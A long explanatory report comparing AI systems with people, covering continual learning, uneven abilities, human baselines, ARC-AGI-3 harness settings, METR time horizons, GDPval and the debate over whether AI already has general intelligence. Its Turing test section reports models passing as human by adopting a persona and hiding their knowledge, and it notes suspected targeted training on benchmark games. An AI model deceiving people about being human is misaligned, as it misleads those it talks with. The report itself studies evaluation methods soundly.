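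Children also see, touch and ask questions, and evolution gave them a brain that is already good at learning. How much evolution contributed is hard to say. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, far too little for anything like a training library, so it can't have supplied the content, but it could have supplied a way of learning that needs less of it. Because part of the child's advantage comes from before birth, the ratio of 110,000 doesn't measure how much better a child's learning method is than a model's. But the learning claim is only about how much each side gains from the same experience, so the source of the advantage doesn't affect it.

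Once trained, models can learn some things from very few examples. Each ARC puzzle gives only a few worked examples of a rule, and Gemini 3 Pro beat the human average on the first set of puzzles. In the sales forecasting task of Asawa and colleagues, systems were already benefiting from experience by the third problem. But in their disease outbreak task, no system learned much, apparently because of misleading correlations in the data, although experts had judged the hidden pattern learnable. These results don't support a general claim that models need huge numbers of examples, but models learn unreliably from a few.

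### Knowing one's own limits

The SimpleQA results suggest that models can get better at recognizing what they don't know. They are worse at noticing when work in progress has gone wrong. *Cognitive Dark Matter* describes an informal test in which leading models of late 2025 had to write a web app for practicing three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they often supplied impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check.

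A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would at least have tried the puzzles. The app already included a chess library that could check positions, but Claude Code didn't use it even after several failures. The paper acknowledges that newer models may well do better.

Its other evidence comes from long tasks. If a task has n steps and the chance of getting each one right is p, the chance of finishing is p^n. The task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time would then be about 0.3 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3, has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, and is 0.04 for people. The paper takes this to mean that people catch and correct their errors, so someone who gets through the early part of a task is likely to finish it.

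That explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one. The human figure pools different people, and a mixture of strong and weak workers would have a similar effect even if nobody corrected anything. The weak workers would fail early, leaving mainly strong ones for the longer tasks.

### Planning actions and keeping track of objects

Prunty and colleagues tried to measure eight abilities separately in six models from Google and OpenAI. They took 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks, including some about routes and positions described in words, and rated each question's demands from 0 to 5 using the method of Zhou and colleagues. They then used a statistical model to estimate each AI's abilities from its pattern of right and wrong answers. The statistical model compares each ability with the question's demand for it, and the ability that is weakest relative to that demand has the most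 influence on the chance of success.

| Ability | Average estimate | Correct on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and meanings) | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.7 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.2 | 56% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (using objects to reach goals) | 1.2 | 57% |
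| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 0.3 | 46% |

This fits the view that models are strong in knowledge and language and weak in dealing with the physical world. All six models had profiles of a similar shape, but the differences in the first column are much larger than those in the second. Most of the questions need nearly all the abilities at once, so the statistical model has to infer which one caused a failure. It is worst at separating the three lowest abilities from the others. The highest estimate, for factual knowledge, is also uncertain because no question demanded level 5 of any ability. It shows that factual knowledge rarely limited the models' performance on these questions, but not how much the models know.

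The researchers tested their method on 20 simulated AIs with known ability profiles, and it recovered the profiles well. However, they generated the simulated answers with the same assumptions they used to analyze them, so real models could still behave differently. They also didn't measure a human profile. A score of 0.3 for object permanence looks infantile, but we don't know from this study whether a person would do better on the same written questions.

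Language models may not stay weak at planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning and simulating actions, while the next-best model scored 2.37. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning were still among Gemini's weakest abilities.

### Why abilities are so uneven

The most common explanation is that models are good at what their training data contain. *Cognitive Dark Matter* develops this idea. A finished essay shows what someone decided to write but not the doubts, false starts and checks that led to it, so a model trained on essays gets little direct evidence of those processes. Companies also concentrate on abilities that benchmarks measure, and the paper finds that their published tests largely neglect abilities that leave little trace in the data. It proposes training models on data about the process, such as eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud and brain activity.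 The hypothesis is reasonable, and recordings of reasoning have already helped with mathematics. Nobody has yet collected enough of the other data to test whether they would make models less jagged.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, offers a simpler picture, in which a model has the right answers at scattered points and has to guess in between. It is like a bridge that is solid near its supports and weakest in the middle of a long span. If half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8, the average span is 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Users therefore meet a model's weak spots more often than the average gap suggests. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters, which makes the bridge better everywhere, but the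 long spans are still four times as long as the short ones.

This is a mathematical model, not an experiment, but something similar appears in practice. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 model versions for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models produced more ideas on average, but the number also varied more from question to question. Spread normally increases somewhat when an average rises and there is no upper limit, so this doesn't show that the stronger models were more uneven relative to their averages.

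*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) suggests another cause, based on an experiment with very small networks. The networks were trained on a game in which weights go into five slots. They had to predict the odds for the next round, which depended on the total weight in the first slot and on earlier rounds. The networks learned the first slot's total, which they needed for the prediction, and little about the other four. After training, a simple program could read the first total from the networks' internal values 97 to 98% of the time, but the others only 5 to 10% of the time.

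The small networks' average error was tiny, but in some specially constructed sequences their predictions were about as far off as if they had used the wrong one of the game's two sets of odds. Their misreadings of the first slot clustered near the cutoffs where a slightly different total would change the prediction. This may be how a large model can do advanced work without fully mastering the basics. However, Tsiokos leaves open whether the finding applies to large systems, and some of the small networks' errors remained even when they received the exact totals.

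### Missing ability or unsuitable test?

A system can fail a test and still have the ability being tested, just as someone who can't read a sign in the dark can still read. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human-Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes an AI system's competence, which is what it can do in principle, from its performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. He recommends making those conditions comparable, for example by giving machines some of the limits that people have. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by slowing the AI down, and their result changed from a clear win for the AI to a tie.

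Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, describe two ways of underestimating models. One is to overlook something incidental that causes a model to fail, such as unclear instructions. The other is to dismiss a model's successful method because people don't use it.

Andrew Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* illustrates the first mistake. Earlier work had suggested that models were worse than people at sentences with clauses inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When large models were given a short prompt that contained much less than the human training, they did better than the people.

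Tests can also overestimate a model's ability. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may pass a test of understanding other minds because it has seen similar puzzles, and then fail in a new situation. Changing a test's format while keeping the ability it requires is a good way to tell whether a result reflects that ability. GPT-5 did much better on the box test when it received a description in words, which suggests that format was part of its problem. The chess app is harder to classify. The models had the knowledge and software to check the positions, but did not use them without being told. That is a real weakness for a user who wants a working app, even if the models are able to check.

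Later models have shown several abilities that AI was said to lack. Besides nested grammar, these include working out a rule from a few pictures and solving balance puzzles in pictures as well as in words. Early AI debaters also couldn't match professional ones. This record is a reason to doubt any claim that a current weakness is permanent, though some weaknesses may not disappear soon. Continual learning in particular has remained difficult since researchers described catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago.

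### Do notes and tools supply the ability?

*Continual Learning Exam* counts a system as learning if experience changes either the model's internal numbers or the notes, skills and other information stored around it. By this definition, a model whose numbers never change can still learn by keeping good notes. Transformer, by contrast, describes learning as updating the model's numbers, so keeping notes would be a workaround rather than learning. *A Definition of AGI* takes a similar view, and its score of zero for GPT-5's memory storage reflects that.

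The better definition depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole system. An office manager who needs a filing assistant has no reason to care where the filing rules are stored, just as clients don't mind if an accountant uses a calculator. The manager needs the system to learn as much as a person would and to use what it has learned at the right time.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested whether stored notes help agents with fixed models on tasks that require knowledge the models lack. Agents succeeded about 6% of the time without memory, about 10% with stored experience, and about 17% with stored instruction. Of 84 tasks that the agent never solved without memory, it solved 22 with instruction and 5 with experience. But it kept only 65% of its earlier successes with instruction, compared with 88% with experience. The margin of error is wide, but the result suggests that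 a system can lose abilities as it accumulates notes, even when the model itself does not change.

Notes also work best for things that someone can put into words, such as the rule "File invoices by client, not by date." An experienced mechanic's ability to recognize a failing engine by its sound is hard to write down, and a model that reads a description of the sound probably won't acquire the same skill. An outside tool, such as a program trained to recognize engine sounds, can sometimes replace such a skill, but somebody has to build one for each new skill. Outside memory therefore already supplies part of what continual learning would provide for facts and explicit rules, but for skills that come only with practice, it mostly relies on substitutes like these tools.

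## Direct comparisons with people on the same tasks and paid work

To find out whether an AI does a job as well as a person, researchers have to give both the same work. The tasks in these studies range from eight-minute puzzle games to freelance projects that take weeks, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers handle the human side of the comparison.

### What a sound human baseline needs

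In January 2021, a Microsoft language model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of reading and reasoning, above the human baseline of 89.8. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had arrived at such baselines. On several of the tests, models had answered every question (more than 3,000 on one test), while people had answered a sample of about 100. Some of the official answers were wrong, and researchers had often reported little about who the people were or what they were paid.

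A half-point lead is not meaningful with samples that small. If people get 90 of 100 questions right, the margin of error is about six points either way. Averaging eight such tests narrows it to about two points, still four times the model's lead. Errors in the official answers further weaken the comparison, because a model can learn to reproduce them from its training examples, while a careful person's correct answer is marked wrong.

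In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues drew up a checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor transparent enough to support many claims about "superhuman" AI.

A sound human baseline needs a large enough sample of the people the claim is about. Participants also need a reason to try, since someone paid a few cents per answer earns more by hurrying. The elite debaters in the persuasion study competed for prizes, which is one reason to take their defeat seriously. People and the AI should also have the same time, tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues add that people should see the same worked examples as the AI and answer in the same format. But the same conditions can suit one side better than the other. For example, a grid of numbers suits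 a language model far better than a person.

### Exams that no single person could pass

Some tests have no human baseline because nobody could take them in full. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, including questions about the tail bones of hummingbirds and the syllables of Biblical Hebrew. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts and described the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Writers received $5,000 for each of the best questions.

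Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, partly because this filter removed questions it could answer, so the score is a poor measure of its knowledge. Scores of later models, such as GPT-5's 25.3%, are more informative because the filter did not use those models.

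Chemistry makes up 7% of the questions, so a chemist who answered all of those and nothing else would score 7%. GPT-5 scored well above that, so it could beat the chemist on the whole exam while doing much worse in chemistry. To match the experts in their own fields, a model would need to score near the top of the scale. The exam's creators say that even such a score would show expert-level performance on questions with known, checkable answers, not the ability to do research independently. Because the experts wrote the questions themselves, the exam doesn't show how often another expert in the same field would get them right.

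### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark so that people could succeed without expert knowledge or special training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy and acts as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

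The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as pictures of keys. They also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a human baseline:

Level score = (baseline actions / player's actions)²

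A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit. Later levels count more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game.

Suppose one player matches the baseline on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth. The score is (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another player finishes the whole game but needs twice as many actions on every level, and scores 25%. The total therefore differs from the share of games won. But Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score at the benchmark's release in March 2026, had learned almost nothing. It scored 0.50%, which is what a model would get by matching the baseline on the first level of about one game in 13 and failing every other level.

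### How well do people do?

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and a successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least some people, though not necessarily most, can solve each game. It accepted a game only if at least two people had finished it, usually out of about ten. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished one of the 25 public games, but only two of 14 finished another. The results for all 25 add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%, and the public games are easier than the private ones that count for the official scores.

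momom2, a commenter on an online forum, accused the foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee high scores for people. That goes too far, since the foundation published its rules and the replays that allow others to check them. But the objection to the "100%" is fair. A statement that people solve every game while AI scores below 1% compares the best few of ten people with a single model.

The baseline is also stricter than "the average person", because it ignores everyone who fails to finish a level. If four of ten players finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 90 actions, the baseline is 40, because the foundation takes the upper of the two middle values. An AI that needs 40 actions gets full marks, and it has done better than seven of the ten players.

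The original baseline was even stricter. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it was the second-best of ten players, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% against it. The foundation later switched to the median finisher because one lucky choice could determine the old baseline, and the model's published score is now 0.50%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that an average person would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the figure is plausible if people finish 42% of the games and get partial credit for others. The average is probably lower on the harder private games.

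### Two scores on the same day

AI scores rose very fast. The table gives results on the private games. The December figures are less certain than the others because they come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Common setup for all models | Developer's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
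| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last two columns differ in what the harness lets the model remember. Models such as GPT-6 Astra reason privately before each move. In the common setup, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Standard harness, that reasoning is lost before the next move, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote. With OpenAI's settings, the model keeps its private reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

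OpenAI had found the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. The official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see only about the last 40 pictures. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

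For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness with maximum effort, which also cost more to run.

A better harness is sometimes just outside help. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On a different game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. A harness like that supplies a strategy that somebody worked out for a particular kind of game. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different, because it adds no information about the games that the model didn't work out itself.

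People also remember why they made their last move, so the 99.9% seems the fairer figure for comparing AI with people, as long as the claim is about the whole system. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, because they all get the same treatment. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could be unfair, but that he accepted it if the settings and costs were clearly reported. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

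### Is GPT-6 Astra human-level at these games?

The results support the single-task claim. With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Even its lower score of 62.7% is probably above the average person's total, if OpenAI's estimate is roughly right. Astra could have earned that score while failing some games completely, so it supports a claim about average performance across the games but not about every game.

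The result also bears on the learning claim, because each action gives the player more experience of the game. Astra had less of this experience than people did but got further. In this respect, it no longer resembles the hypothetical AI described at the start, which barely improved with practice. But this is learning within a single game, and the test doesn't require a model to remember the game a week later. Astra had also been trained on far more text than any person has read, which would count against it under Chollet's own definition of intelligence.

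Counting only actions favors the AI in another way. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. People in a 90-minute session who earn $5 for each game they finish have good reason to try things out, because thinking uses up their time and pressing a key takes almost none. People who were paid more for using fewer actions might set a considerably tougher baseline.

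Other conditions favor people, who see a colored picture while models receive it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the benchmark. If so, some of the early failures occurred because models misperceived the board. The foundation's paper disputes this, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same text when given the right strategy. Models, however, can consult their written notes, while the people had no notepad. In the box test, a written record helped people considerably.

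Astra's 99.9% score cost ARC Prize $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human participants cost roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

The games may also no longer be unfamiliar to the models. On an earlier ARC benchmark, Gemini 3 used the correct code for turning numbers into colors without being given it. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that Gemini's training included ARC puzzles. The private games differ from the public ones to make such preparation less useful, but that doesn't rule it out. According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not explain Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.2%. The Decoder considered targeted training a plausible cause and reported that independent tests suggested smaller gains.

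With such preparation, even a small specialized system can get a substantial score. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2. A program that small isn't generally intelligent. Astra is a general-purpose model that also does many other things, so this result doesn't mean that its score came from special preparation. But the score alone isn't enough to distinguish general ability from special preparation.

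ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life, and success at them may not make a model more useful. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that he found it more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason to look at work as well as games.

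### The winner can depend on the time allowed

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as running code, without a person directing each step. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and 1 meant matching a strong solution prepared in advance.

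With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, and a good way to use their extra time was to start again repeatedly and keep the best result. The experts started slowly, partly because they had to learn the code, but they kept building on what they learned. For the 32-hour comparison, the researchers also combined several attempts by different experts instead of having one person work for 32 hours.

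The models in that study are now two years old, and the time at which people overtake AI has very likely changed. The long sessions in *EdgeBench* suggest that newer agents do build on their earlier work. A comparison at a single deadline can still favor either side, depending on how much time it allows.

### What a 16-hour time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by the time people need to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve that shows how an agent's success rate falls as the human time increases. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet,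 from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model can be left to work alone for two working days.

The 16 hours are the person's time. The AI might finish the same task in 40 minutes, or fail after ten. It also fails half the time at that length. The curve has the form

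Success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, which is about the ratio reported for recent models, b is 0.86. For a horizon of 16 hours, this gives:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
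| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

An employer who needs 95% reliability could therefore count on this AI for tasks that take a person about half an hour. The employer might also accept a 50% success rate on much longer tasks if the results are easy to check, because the AI can try again.

The human times also come from people who were new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that held generally, a 16-hour task would take a maintainer about one to three hours. The tasks are also self-contained and mostly scored automatically, whereas real jobs involve unclear instructions and other people. The horizon is a good way to track progress in software, but it doesn't measure how much of a job an AI can do.

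### Samples of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to ordinary jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. The 1,320 tasks include producing legal documents, nursing care plans and financial spreadsheets, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or whether they are equally good.

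At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was at least as good as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. The company has released several stronger models since.

By contrast, AI agents have failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as an architectural design, an animated video or a small computer game. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and the best result in early 2026 was still below 5%.

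These two results are compatible. The freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, about four times as long as the GDPval tasks. Many also required video, sound or three-dimensional models, while GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, which suit language models much better. The AI's failures on the freelance projects included damaged files, missing parts and work that looked amateurish. It did best on projects such as editing audio, making images and writing reports.

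GDPval's professionals wrote tasks that somebody could complete from a single set of instructions. This leaves out much of a normal working week, such as finding out what a client really wants. The freelance projects are complete products, but they also come with a finished brief, and they over-represent design and media compared with the whole economy. So neither percentage estimates the share of jobs that AI can do.

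An employer also learns little about the other 17% from a GDPval score of 83%, because a slightly clumsy slide and a dangerous dose in a care plan both count as one loss. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a small lead of one model over another may reflect taste. But a rise from 47.6% to 83% in about six months is far too large to be explained by taste.

### Research without a known answer

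In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a person has already produced a good result for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two AI research projects whose results had not yet been published. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

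The agents could build and run experiments, but the finished research did not satisfy the people who knew the question best. The July 2026 study covers only two cases, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question they have spent months on. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the result fits a pattern in the other comparisons. AI does best when somebody has already defined the task and there is a quick way to check the work. It is easy to check whether a player has won an ARC game or whether a program runs faster, but there is no similarly quick way to tell that an experiment has answered the wrong question.

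### Which comparison supports which claim

Each of these designs can support a different claim, and none can stand in for the rest.

| Design | AI compared with | A high score can show | It can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | the expert who wrote each question | expert knowledge across many fields | whether the AI can do research |
| ARC-AGI-3 | the median player who finished each level | fast learning of new, rule-based games | whether the learning lasts |
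| RE-Bench | experts with the same total time | who is ahead at a given deadline | who would be ahead at another |
| METR's time horizon | skilled people new to the project | how hard a software task the AI can do half the time | how long it can work unsupervised |
| GDPval | one experienced professional per task | good work on well-defined office tasks | how harmful the failures are |
| Remote Labor Index | the freelancer who did the project | finished products a client would accept | performance in jobs outside freelancing |
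| Research case studies | the original authors' standards | whether experts accept open-ended work | how often this would happen in general |

The research lacks a comparison like the one an employer makes when hiring. An AI and several new employees would do the same job for three months, with the same manager, changing instructions and no reset between tasks. This would be slow and expensive, and the model would probably be out of date by the end. But it would test knowledge, judgment and lasting learning together, and a person's weak first week would not decide the result.

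## The argument that human-level intelligence has already been reached

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that the evidence already shows that AI has general intelligence, so nobody needs to wait for such a trial. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. *Nature* published the article as an invited comment in February 2026, and philosophers and AI researchers began disputing it within days.

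Others had made the claim before. As Krakauer recounts, the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" had pointed to GPT-4's success on novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Noema's "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" compared the leading language models of its day with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. Chen and colleagues set out more fully what general intelligence does and doesn't require.

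### Four premises

Their argument has four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superhuman skill.
4. Current language models show enough breadth and depth of ability to meet the standard we apply to people.

They conclude that we should credit these models with general intelligence too.

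The article assumes the first premise and sets aside the view, which LeCun shares, that people don't have general intelligence either. The argument can survive without that premise, because models could still match people if people turn out to be specialists. Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

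The second premise relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what we observe. If a student solves unfamiliar problems, explains each step and catches her own mistakes, we conclude that she understands the subject, because luck or cheating would explain this less well. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the argument's proponents as saying that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates, for both machines and people.

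The third premise rules out demands that people don't meet either. Nobody knows everything, and nobody can control eight limbs independently as an octopus can, but we don't count these limits against human intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in them. The authors set no exact threshold and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that leading models have reached the first two, and they don't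 require the third because few people reach it.

### The 2025 Turing test

The best-known evidence for the lowest level comes from a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon.)

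In each game, one participant, the interrogator, spent up to five minutes messaging another participant and an AI on a split screen. The software delayed the AI's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. The table shows how often interrogators judged the AI to be the human.

| AI | Students | Online workers | Overall |
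|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't pretend to know much. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate.

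If interrogators couldn't tell the AI from the person, they would judge the AI to be the human 50% of the time. A rate of 73% means that they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have given the right answer in 73% of those games.

An earlier version of the Turing test gave each interrogator only one conversation partner. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. The version with two partners is probably harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

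Neither version of the Turing test reveals much about reasoning. In the 2025 study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so a model had to hide what it knew to seem human. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. The exam results at the second level are much better evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

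### New problems and world models

The *Nature* article answers ten objections. The most familiar is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training text without understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. The olympiad results count against this because the problems are new every year.

One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* still thinks the objection was dismissed too quickly. The commenter says models can only interpolate, or fill the gaps between examples they have seen, although most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replies that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the data breaks down when data have many dimensions. If a new example has 1,000 independent features, each with a 99% chance of lying within the range of the training data, the chance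 that all of them do is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Nearly every new example would therefore count as going beyond the data.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that AI solved some of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős mainly by searching and recombining known techniques. But mathematicians also do a lot of that, and finding a combination that works takes more than repeating old text. The claim that models must fail on new problems is no longer credible. Models may still fail more often as problems become less familiar, but the argument in *Nature* is compatible with that.

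Another objection is that models have no internal picture of how the world works. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, such as what would happen to a full glass if someone tilted the table.

This is a reasonable test, but a model can pass it on one subject and fail it on another. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label five body parts. They drew the possum well, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter suspects this is an engineering problem, because developers often train the image software separately and attach it later. Either way, the reply refutes the claim that models have no world model, but it doesn't show that their world model is as complete as a person's.

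### Bodies and goals

Some critics think general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated with us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, counters that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious version of the objection is that an intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings.

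The reply successfully answers the objection that intelligence requires a body. Conner's version of the objection is harder to dismiss, but an AI agent also gets feedback when it runs a program and reads the error message. The agent may be unable to retain what it learns from this feedback, but that would be a problem of memory, not of lacking a body.

On agency, Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. They would still consider such an oracle intelligent.

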